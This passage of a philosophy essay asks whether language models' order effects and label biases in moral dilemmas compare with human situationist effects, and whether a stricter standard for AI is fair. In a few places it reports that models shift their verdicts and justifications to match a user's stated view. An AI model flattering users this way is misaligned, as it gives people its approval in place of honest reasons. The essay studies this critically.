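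Neither experiment is a reliable guide to the size of such influences. The dime experiment had only 41 participants, and Warmke acknowledges that it had replication problems, although he thinks other experiments support the influence of mood on helping. Converted in the same way as the disease problem, its result is an effect size of about 2.9, twice that of the 1981 framing effect and implausibly large for a dime. Warmke cites no attempt to replicate the seminarian experiment. He sets these doubts aside because he considers the wider body of research robust, and because we can ask what kinds of influence would undermine responsibility whatever the individual studies show. The second reason is stronger, because many small experiments on disgust failed when other researchers repeated them.

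Early situationists used these findings to question whether people have stable characters, while the later challenge is about responsibility. In *Freedom, responsibility and the challenge of situationism*, Nelkin (2005) writes that the research makes us wonder whether we regularly act with the capacities that responsibility requires. She worries that the participants seem "stuck", as if the situation prevented them from acting for good reasons. Acting for bad reasons wouldn't by itself raise this worry, since people who do that can still be responsible.

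Warmke distinguishes three ways this could happen. A hurried student might not notice the man, might notice him without seeing his condition as a reason to stop, or might see the reason but be unable to act on it. Not noticing is usually an ordinary excuse, not a sign of a defective capacity. If you don't know there is a gold bar behind your bathroom wall, you aren't responding badly to reasons by leaving it there. Order effects can't be excused this way, because everyone who judges Switch has read that one person will die and five will live. If order effects reveal a defect, it is in how people recognise or weigh the reasons, which makes it a defect of receptivity.

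### Capacity and performance

Brink argues in *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity* that the experiments show how people performed rather than what they were capable of. On his account, blame is fair only if a person had a *fair opportunity* to avoid doing wrong, which requires both competence in recognising and acting on reasons and freedom from coercion and duress. Nobody threatened the seminarians, so their only possible excuse is that the hurry impaired their competence.

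Brink compares moral competence with skill at golf. A good player sometimes misses an easy putt and a poor one sometimes holes a long putt, so instead of relying on a single result, we should ask whether the person would regularly succeed in somewhat different circumstances. Brink finds evidence of this kind in Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give a "learner" what they believed were electric shocks. In the original version, 62.5% went up to the maximum, compared with 30% when participants had to place the learner's hand on the shock plate and 20% when the experimenter left the room. When participants chose the level themselves, 95% refused to go past the point at which the learner protested. Different people took part in each version, so Brink has to assume that those who obeyed in one were much like those who refused in another.

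On Brink's account, someone who condemns the switch after seeing Push is fully responsible for that judgment. Most people accept the switch when they see it first, and reversing the order is a modest change, so she very likely had the capacity to judge otherwise. She doesn't need to know that the order influenced her, because Brink denies that responsibility requires insight into one's own psychology. The comparison with golf is imperfect, though, because everyone can see whether a putt goes in, whereas philosophers disagree about Switch, so we can't say which of her two possible verdicts would be mistaken. Success in moral judgment has to mean something like giving the relevant reasons their proper weight, which is much harder to observe.

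Warmke, who defends a similar view, raises a difficulty for it. If smells, colours and the order of questions constantly determined what we did, it would be odd to insist that our capacity to respond to reasons was intact and that we just kept failing to use it. At some point, repeated performance errors are evidence that the competence is missing. Brink's requirement of regular success seems to imply the same, but he doesn't say how regular it must be.

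### Capacities that depend on circumstances

Vargas (2013), in *Situationism and Moral Responsibility*, considers the threat genuine and thinks that answering it requires giving up some familiar assumptions about responsible agency. According to Warmke, Vargas holds that a person's capacity to respond to reasons depends on the type of circumstance. To find out whether a hurried student could respond to a stranger's need, we would look at how he responds in other situations where he is hurried. The same person may therefore be responsible when he has time but not when he is late.

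For order effects, the question on this view is how well people respond to differences between cases when they have just judged Push. In an experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, participants who started from Switch rated it 1.9 points more favourably than Push, while those who started from Push rated Switch only 0.5 points more favourably. If the differences between the cases are real moral reasons, judging Push first seems to have made people less receptive to them for a while. That might excuse some of their mistakes, although the experiment was small.

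In *Situations and Responsiveness to Reasons*, Sartorio points out that any account that tests a capacity by imagining other situations needs a principled way to decide which circumstances to hold fixed. If we imagine the student without the hurry, we learn little about what he could do while hurried, but if we hold everything fixed, we learn only what he did. Likewise, a woman who condemns flipping the switch passes the test if we can change the order of the cases, but could fail it if we must keep the order fixed.

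Sartorio avoids the problem by making responsibility depend only on how the action or judgment actually came about. If a woman condemned flipping the switch, it matters whether she did so from leftover aversion or from a wish to treat like cases alike, but not what she would have said if she had seen the cases in another order. The explanation of the asymmetry between Switch and Push therefore matters more on Sartorio's view than on Brink's, and psychologists have not settled which explanation is right.

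### Degrees of responsibility

McKenna and Warmke (2017), in *Does Situationism Threaten Free Will and Moral Responsibility?*, defend *pessimistic realism*, the view that adults are generally responsible but that trivial circumstances affect them more than they would like to think. On this view, such circumstances either interfere with a person's use of an intact capacity or slightly narrow the range of reasons she can respond to, without pushing her below the threshold for responsibility. A person swayed by presentation order would still be responsible for her verdict, though Warmke adds that knowing how easily people are swayed should perhaps make us blame them less.

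Marcela Herdova and Stephen Kearns also think people affected by such circumstances usually stay above the threshold, but they treat responsibility as a matter of degree. On their view, someone whose verdict depended on the order of the cases would be somewhat less responsible for it than someone whose verdict did not. Warmke disagrees, because he thinks a person either is or isn't responsible for an act and that only the appropriate amount of blame varies.

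Coates and Swenson suggest that the less a situation would have to change for someone to act on a good reason, the more responsible she is for not acting on it. They contrast Marcia with Thomas, who breaks the same promise because he wants to watch a favourite movie and would presumably leave his couch for much less than a million dollars. By this measure, a woman who would withdraw her condemnation of the switch if someone reminded her of the five people is more responsible for that condemnation than a woman who would need hours of argument.

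The disagreement about degrees matters little to the parity argument, because people swayed by order remain responsible on either view. Vargas's account matters more, because if responsibility depends on circumstances, premise 2 holds for ordinary adults in most situations but not all. The fair question about a model would then be in which situations, if any, it responds to reasons well enough.

### Four tests for an inconsistent judge

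These arguments suggest four questions about an inconsistency: how often an irrelevant factor decides the verdict, whether it decides clear cases or only close ones, whether the resulting pattern makes sense, and whether the judge can correct the inconsistency. Order affects both people who judge Switch after Push and the four leading models that Tennant and colleagues tested, so it is useful to compare them.

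The problem Warmke raises for Brink depends partly on how often errors occur, because someone who has a capacity can err occasionally but not constantly. In Lanteri and colleagues' experiment, order decided the verdict on Switch for 16% to 28% of people, and it changed 13% to 22% of the models' verdicts. These figures measure different things. The human figure is the share of people who change their verdict on one case known to be sensitive to order, while the model figure is the share of 200 dilemmas on which a single model changes its advice.

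An overall reversal rate also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose one judge reverses 30% of her verdicts on close cases and 1% on clear ones, while another reverses 10% on both. If half of their cases are close, the first judge reverses 15.5% of her verdicts and looks less consistent than the second. If only a tenth are close, she reverses 3.9% and looks much more consistent.

Most people would rather have a judge who is inconsistent in close cases than one who is inconsistent in clear cases. When a judge reverses a verdict in a clear case, one of the verdicts was plainly wrong, whereas both may be defensible in a close case. People's firm judgment about Push seems safe from order effects. Their judgment about flipping the switch is not, although 94% of Lanteri's participants accepted it when they saw it first. That level of agreement would normally suggest a clear case, but it evidently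 doesn't show how firmly each person holds the view.

Few studies have applied this test to language models. Tennant and colleagues used only contested dilemmas, so their flip rates don't show what happens in clear cases. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared verdicts with a reference answer and 28 measured consistency, but only 10 checked whether verdicts stayed within the range of reasonable views. Moving between two reasonable answers is a much smaller fault than sometimes giving an unreasonable one, and a flip rate doesn't distinguish them.

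Fischer and Ravizza's observer can often make sense of an order effect in a person, who may simply want to judge Switch the same way as the previous case. The models' pattern also makes some sense, since they responded to new facts but not to small talk, and the user's last point could be a clue to what she cares about.

A pattern can make sense without being a response to moral reasons, though. Tennant and colleagues found that when a user stated a view, the models changed both their verdicts and their justifications to fit it, a failure they call *moral deliberative sycophancy*. An observer can easily understand this as a way of pleasing the user. But Fischer and Ravizza require that some of the reasons an agent recognises be moral ones, and a model that defends whichever conclusion the user prefers is responding to the user's approval instead.

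The evidence on this test is also limited because the experiments have required little skill from people or models in noticing what matters morally. Snoswell and colleagues report that nearly all the evaluations describe scenarios in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant details. Only one of the 69 papers made a model find those details in unfiltered information. Trolley experiments also give people details that have already been selected.

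McKenna and Warmke end hopefully, suggesting that people may be able to strengthen their agency against such influences. A person who learns about order effects can make a habit of thinking about Switch on its own before comparing it with Push, and can keep that habit for years. Most people have no such habit, and brief reflection did not protect even philosophers from order effects. A model doesn't normally retain such a lesson from one conversation to the next.

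Responsibility for a particular verdict may not require the ability to correct oneself later. Brink's account doesn't even require people to know what influenced them. But we blame people partly because they may do better next time, and criticizing a model in one conversation usually has no effect after that conversation ends. A model's failure to learn is therefore a clearer reason to doubt that blaming it serves a purpose than to doubt that it judged badly this time.

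### Whether there is a judgment to attribute

All four tests assume that a verdict expresses a judgment. If a model answers "(B)" whichever act "(B)" stands for, it may not have judged either act. Calling it inconsistent would then be misleading, since two answers contradict each other only if both express a view about the same thing. Similarly, if we tossed a coin for each version of a dilemma and got different results, that would not be moral inconsistency.

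The objection is most convincing when the presentation almost fully determines the answer. Tennant and colleagues mention earlier findings that superficial formatting changes can reverse up to 98% of a model's judgments. Random choice between two answers would reverse only about half, so at a rate of 98% the answer depended on the format and very little on the case. If all model verdicts were like this, premise 3 of the parity argument would be false, because people who condemn the switch after Push do hold a view about flipping the switch.

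Most results fall between the extremes, and a simple calculation separates the influence of the label from the influence of the act. Suppose a model must choose between two acts. Let *p*ᴬ be the probability that it chooses the first act when that act has the label "(A)", and *p*ᴮ the probability that it chooses the same act when the labels are swapped. Then

label effect = *p*ᴬ − *p*ᴮ, and content effect = *p*ᴬ + *p*ᴮ − 1.

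A model that always answers "(A)" has *p*ᴬ = 1 and *p*ᴮ = 0, so its label effect is 1 and its content effect is 0. A model that always chooses the first act has the opposite scores. If *p*ᴬ is 0.95 and *p*ᴮ is 0.55, the label effect is 0.4 and the content effect is 0.5. Both the label and the acts themselves strongly influence this model's answer.

A content effect of zero in one case doesn't show that a model has no moral judgments. Someone who always takes the right-hand one of two identical tins can still judge that a rusty tin is worse than an undamaged one. Similarly, Llama 3.1 70B chose much more consistently between people and pets than between men and women, where there may be nothing to judge. A model can therefore be unstable in hard cases and still have settled judgments in clear ones, so the objection has to be made case by case. It still partly applies to this model in clear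 cases, because reversing the labels also made it choose a needless killing more often.

A large content effect doesn't prove judgment either, because the model may be reacting to a word such as "killed" rather than to the reason against killing. Researchers still disagree about whether language models reason or only produce text that resembles reasoning. Snoswell and colleagues add that a model's understanding of moral concepts doesn't predict whether it behaves accordingly, which they find unsurprising because language models are "not integrated individuals". If they are right, it is doubtful that two conflicting answers from separate conversations come from one judge who ought to reconcile them.

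### Ownership, knowledge and consciousness

A model could pass all four tests and still not be responsible. Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism behind an action to be the agent's own. They think people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which involves seeing themselves as the source of what they do and as fair targets of praise and blame. A developer could easily train a model to write that it accepts responsibility, but this would be weak evidence that it sees itself this way. It is also unclear which mechanism would be the model's own, since its answers depend on instructions and software that other people can change at any time.

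An agent's history may matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* treats personal history and manipulation as a separate debate about whether people are responsible for acting on values that someone else deliberately gave them. Few people are in this position, but chatbots normally are, because developers deliberately train them to respond in certain ways.

Knowledge is another proposed condition for responsibility. Husak (2025) argues in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?* that Brink's account can't explain why ignorance of wrongdoing affects how culpable someone is. A model may recognise the reasons in a dilemma but be unable to tell whether the dilemma is a test or whether a real person will act on its advice.

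Some philosophers also think that only a conscious being can be responsible, for instance because blame is meant to make a wrongdoer feel guilt. A system with no experiences could pass every test of consistency, so patterns of verdicts can't settle whether a model is conscious. Snoswell and colleagues make no claim about whether models can be culpable. When they write that a model ought to have acted differently, they mean that its failure could justify blaming the user or the developer.

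## Whether a stricter standard for AI is a double standard

A *double standard* applies different thresholds to two agents that do not differ in any relevant way. Regulators test the eyesight of pilots but not of cyclists, and this is not a double standard because a pilot's mistake can kill hundreds of people. Anyone who calls a stricter standard for AI a double standard therefore has to show that no difference between people and AI systems justifies it. The relevance of a difference depends on the purpose of the standard.

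A standard of consistency can help decide who is morally responsible, whose advice or decisions people may rely on, or whether an experiment has compared two judges fairly. These questions can have different answers. For example, we rely on thermometers but don't hold them responsible for anything, and we blame a reckless friend for bad advice even when nobody should have relied on it.

Failing the standard for reliance also has different consequences from failing the standard for responsibility. A surgeon who fails the first has to stop operating, while a patient with severe dementia who fails the second is not blamed. A stricter standard for responsibility would therefore excuse AI systems and leave the people who build and use them to answer for any harm. The complaint that AI systems are treated worse than people makes most sense for reliance.

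### Demands for transparency

The best-known argument against a double standard for AI is in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), where Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that critics expect too much of automated decisions because they overestimate how transparent human ones are. A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but she can't describe the process in her brain that gave each reason its weight, and people often invent their reasons afterwards. Yet in 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. If a full explanation has to cover the system's inner workings, no human could meet the equivalent demand. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what decides.

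People seem to ask more of machines than of other people. Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) report that participants in three experiments demanded more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. According to Young (2022) in a digest for the British Psychological Society, the psychologists think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how others decide. If so, the extra demand is partly based on a mistake. It could still be justified for other reasons, so these experiments don't show that it is unfair. They also concern transparency, and people might react differently to evidence that an adviser's verdicts depend on the order of the facts.

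The parity argument about transparency applies to consistency up to a point. A rule that excluded every adviser whose verdicts could change with order or wording would exclude all human advisers, including specialists in ethics. Someone who relies on people who show order effects needs a further reason to reject a model whose order effects are equally large.

Zerilli and colleagues accept one such reason. They write that a double standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since there would otherwise be little point in using it. They don't think this justifies a higher standard of transparency, because they knew of nobody who had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. But a model can be made less prone to order effects than a person, because averaging its answers across both orders removes them. This doesn't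 work with one person, who remembers the first version when answering the second. By Zerilli and colleagues' reasoning, a stricter standard for relying on AI may be fair here.

Philosophers who defend a double standard for transparency point out that people design algorithms and can change them. They use the example of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor gave false readings to the software that stabilised the aircraft. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Describing the software as "believing" that the nose was too high would not have helped them. These philosophers argue that we are more responsible for what software does because we have more control over its design than over the design of brains.

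Position bias is a similar fault. A developer can discover it by swapping the order of the options, and one who then releases the model unchanged has done something wrong. This supports a stricter standard for relying on a model, but the added responsibility falls on the developer. It gives us no reason to require more consistency from a model before we count the model itself as responsible.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that AI may be as transparent as people but still thinks it should meet a higher standard. Hill argues that hidden processes in people are relatively stable, similar from person to person, and safe, because they evolved slowly in similar environments. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data, programming and goals, so their hidden processes may produce decisions that no person would make, including new forms of discrimination.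 Hill thinks we shouldn't trust new kinds of people with our decisions either, if they changed as quickly and varied as much. On this view the stricter standard isn't a double standard, because it would apply to anyone with those features.

Hill's contrast holds for order effects, but it is less sharp than he suggests. Studies spanning more than 25 years have found that people rate Switch lower when they judge Push first. The effects of new labels, however, vary greatly between AI models, and GPT-4o's answers to one prompt changed within nine days. But people also differ in which irrelevant factors sway them, and AI's unfamiliarity is mainly a reason to test each model and each version of it. Once a model has passed a thorough test, we may understand its inconsistencies better than those of an untested human adviser.

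### Fair conditions in an experiment

A scientific comparison has to give both judges a fair chance to show what they can do. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) warns against *anthropofabulation*, judging nonhumans by an exaggerated picture of human competence. He describes comparisons in which children sat on the lap of someone they knew while strangers tested chimpanzees behind Plexiglas. The children's better results looked like evidence of greater intelligence. Buckner thinks critics of neural networks make the same mistake when they criticize the networks for brittleness (large changes in output after small changes in input) without examining how people perform.

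Buckner limits his argument to tasks such as recognising images and playing games. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) extends it to grammar, where researchers may demand near-perfect accuracy from a model but dismiss a person's errors as slips. In moral judgment, the equivalent mistake is to assume that a competent person's flip rate is zero. Retests suggest it is around 20% for hard cases even when nothing has changed. Following Buckner's advice would mean measuring people's flip rate.

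Researchers often don't compare AI inconsistency with human inconsistency on the same task. According to Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg conclude from their relabelling experiment that chatbots behave fundamentally differently from beings with moral values. They may be right, since the label "(B)" seems unlikely to reverse many people's verdicts, but the experiment had no human participants.

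Buckner also distrusts words such as "real" and "genuine" in claims about what machines lack, because critics can redefine them whenever a machine passes a test. Someone who thinks inconsistency rules out "genuine" moral reasoning should state in advance how much inconsistency is too much, and then check whether people stay below that limit.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out another asymmetry. Researchers readily suspect that a model succeeded without the ability being tested, but they rarely consider that a model may have failed despite having it. The paper calls this neglect *auxiliary oversight*, because it overlooks obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, Hu and Frank tested whether models can distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence is better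 often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to each. The question required the model to report a judgment about grammar, which is a separate skill from following the grammar. In a similar example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model can't answer a psychological test in the required format but still assigns suitable probabilities to the possible answers.

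Unequal preparation can also create a false difference between people and models. In one experiment, people did better than models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got no examples. When he added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

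An order-effect study should give people and models the same instructions and practice, and collect verdicts in several formats. Huang's results show that format matters, since models' ratings were steadier than their "yes" or "no" answers. If an order effect appears when a model must reply with a letter but disappears when it answers in its own words, the format probably caused it.

But this defence doesn't cover every inconsistency, because Millière and Rathkopf count an obstacle as auxiliary only if it is conceptually separate from the ability under test. Matching a verdict to the label "(B)" is separate from judging the act, but giving a reason the same weight whether it comes first or last is part of judging well, so failing to do this is a flaw in the model's judgment.

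Millière and Rathkopf also criticise *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it doesn't work as a person does. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if people use a different method. Similarly, a model may show order effects because it tracks a long conversation poorly, and a person may show them because they want to be consistent. That difference alone wouldn't make the model the worse judge. Their criterion is how general and flexible each judge's method is, so a study should include unfamiliar cases as well as famous ones.

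Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, proposes three ways to make experiments comparing humans and machines fairer. His examples come from vision research, but each has a counterpart for moral judgment.

| Firestone's proposal | Example from vision | Counterpart in an order-effect study |
|---|---|---|
| Limit machines like humans | Attackers altered images to fool networks that saw through a simulated retina; the images also fooled people who saw them briefly | Put Push and Switch in one conversation, so that the model's first verdict is still there when it gives the second |
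| Limit humans like machines | People had to label meaningless patterns from a machine's list, and agreed with the machine more often than chance | Make people answer in one word, with no option to refuse or explain |
| Adapt the task to each | Networks seemed to lack a humanlike pattern in recognising fragments of images, but showed it when researchers chose fragments suited to networks | Choose dilemmas that are equally close calls for each judge |

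These changes can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but the shape of their vocal tracts might be the only reason. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Likewise, Firestone describes image-recognition networks that could not learn to tell whether two shapes were the same, and none of the usual excuses explained the failure. If models still reversed more verdicts than people after all three changes, the difference would probably be more than an artefact of the test.

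This kind of fairness matters for science and for responsibility, because both depend on what a judge is capable of. It matters less when deciding whether to rely on a judge. If a hospital's chatbot gives one-word answers that depend on the order of the options, it doesn't help patients that the same model would be consistent in another format. The hospital can change the format, but until it does, people should judge the chatbot by the answers it gives.

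### Two advisers with the same flip rate

Snoswell and colleagues note that developers increasingly deploy language models as moral advisers. Suppose a human ethics adviser sees 50 clients a year and a model advises a million. Each client gives one point for an act and one against, and both advisers reverse their advice on 20% of dilemmas when the points come in the opposite order. If one of the two answers is mistaken whenever they differ, and clients are equally likely to use either order, then order causes mistaken advice for 10% of clients, which is 5 of the human adviser's and 100,000 of the model's.

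The larger number doesn't by itself justify a stricter standard. Without the model, a million people would need 20,000 human advisers, who would also give 100,000 of those people mistaken advice. But the model's mistakes cluster differently. Suppose a news story leads every client to ask about the same dilemma and to give the two points in the same order. Each human adviser has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, so if the advisers' mistakes are independent, about 2,000 of them will. The model has the same 10% chance, but if it answers identical questions identically, a mistake would mislead every client. The table shows how many clients would receive mistaken advice because of order, with ranges that cover about 95% of outcomes.

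| | 20,000 human advisers | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Everyone brings the same dilemma | 96,000 to 104,000 | None (90% chance) or 1,000,000 (10% chance) |
| Clients bring 100 equally common dilemmas | 99,000 to 101,000 | 50,000 to 160,000 |

The risk of a very bad outcome is therefore much greater with the model, although the gap shrinks as the dilemmas become more varied. Human mistakes aren't fully independent either. If all 20,000 advisers had just judged Push, many would judge Switch more harshly. Some people's decisions also affect millions. Zerilli and colleagues mention supreme courts, whose rulings bind a whole country, and argue that a person with that much influence should meet the same high standard as an equally influential algorithm.

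That reply is right, but it doesn't make the stricter standard unfair. It means the standard should depend on how many people the decisions affect, and a popular model affects more people than an ordinary adviser does. None of this changes the standard for responsibility. An adviser doesn't become less able to recognise reasons when she gains clients, though she would deserve more blame for being careless with those reasons.

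Mistaken advice does harm only if people follow it. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed people advice from an early version of ChatGPT, which had argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five. The advice influenced people's judgments of trolley cases even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence. The size of the effect may have changed now that people have years of experience with chatbots. But if people don't notice how much advice sways them, we can't count on them to correct for an adviser's inconsistency.

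### Manipulation and the cost of testing

An inconsistent adviser is also easier to manipulate. Suppose a company wants the model to approve of something, and each new wording of the question reverses the model's answer in 20% of dilemmas. If the wordings work independently, the chance that at least one of ten reverses a given answer is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

If every wording affects the same unstable dilemmas, the chance stays at 20%. The true figure probably lies in between, because close calls are easier to reverse than clear cases. A human adviser would become suspicious long before the tenth version, whereas the company can give the model each one in a new conversation. Once the company finds a wording that works, it can show that wording to every user.

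Advertisers and campaigners also exploit framing effects in people, and they reach millions. However, they have to test their wording on many people, and it sways only some of the audience. Models differ from people here only in degree, but the difference is large enough to support a stricter standard for relying on models wherever someone with an interest in the answer controls the wording. For both people and models, responsibility depends on how easily wording changes the verdict in clear cases.

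Another relevant difference is that a model can be tested faster and at a lower cost per client. Estimating a flip rate of 20% to within two percentage points takes about 1,500 dilemmas, each judged in both orders. Software can put these to a model quickly, but the human adviser would need 30 years to see that many clients. Testing with one year's 50 clients would give a margin of error of 11 points either way. If a thorough test cost £50,000, it would add 5 pence per client for the model and £1,000 per client for the adviser.

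If inconsistency is less expensive to correct in models than in people, that could justify a stricter standard for models even if both were equally inconsistent, just as it is reasonable to demand a precaution that costs 5 pence but not the same one at £1,000. A repair to a model can also reach every user at once, whereas 20,000 human advisers would each need training, and training in philosophy has not reliably reduced order effects.

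These advantages are smaller in practice than the arithmetic suggests. A test result may no longer hold after the next update, so the developer has to repeat the test. Repairs may also fail, or they may make other judgments less stable, as happened when De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues retrained a model. Still, a developer who could have found a fault cheaply and didn't look has a weak excuse. The model doesn't control how much its developer spends on testing, so the low cost doesn't affect whether the model is responsible.

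### Judges, doctors and a worldwide audience

We already expect more of professionals than of ordinary adults. Judges have to give reasons, other courts can overturn many of their decisions, and doctors have to keep their knowledge up to date. We still hold people responsible for what they do even if they would make poor judges. A model that helps decide who gets a transplant should therefore meet at least the standard for doctors who make that decision, because the standard of an average adult would be too low.

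However, professional standards don't usually include tests for order effects. Zerilli and colleagues cite research suggesting that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors, and they note that appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Requiring a model to pass a flip-rate test before it advised a court would go beyond what we now ask of judges. The comparison with professionals can't justify that extra step by itself, but the clustering of errors and the ease of testing can. Where a precaution is also easy for people, fairness may require raising the human standard. For example, panel members could read the evidence in different orders before discussing it.

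Another proposed difference is that a machine, unlike a person, can't lose its job or go to prison for bad decisions. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need such incentives because their motives can lead them to decide badly, and that machines have no such motives. This reply is weaker for language models than for the decision tools they had in mind in 2019. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward the kind of sycophancy that Tennant and colleagues found. Since penalties can't deter the model, people who rely on it need other protection, such as tests before release and penalties for the developer.

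Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors argue in *Nature* (2026) that producing morally appropriate answers, which they call *moral performance*, isn't enough. They distinguish it from *moral competence*, which means producing such answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A University of Alabama at Birmingham report quotes them as saying that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". They also consider evidence of competence important for justifying moral attributions to models. Order effects count against a model on both points, because the order of the facts isn't morally relevant. But the same reasoning applies to people, so it doesn't support a higher threshold of responsibility for models.

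Haas and colleagues add that moral pluralism, the existence of many reasonable moral outlooks, "demands a new standard for globally deployed artificial intelligence". The human adviser's 50 clients may all come from one town, and any who dislike her outlook can go elsewhere. But the model may have a million users in societies with very different views on, for example, whether adult children should care for their parents at home. Good advice about moving a father into a care home may depend on what he and his family expect of each other.

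A model that gave every family the same answer could pass any test for order effects and still advise many of them badly. A test that counted every difference between users as inconsistency would penalise a model for responding to relevant facts. A stricter standard therefore has to separate differences in advice that reflect relevant facts from those that don't, which is particularly hard when users write in different languages. A question in Japanese about a family's move may suggest what the family expects, but the language itself is no reason for or against moving. Researchers could state those expectations explicitly, translate the whole description, and check whether the advice stays the same.

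Pluralism supports this broader standard only for deciding whether to rely on a system that serves many communities. A person who understands only the customs of her own village can still be responsible for how she treats her neighbours. Likewise, if models can be responsible at all, they shouldn't need to understand every society first.
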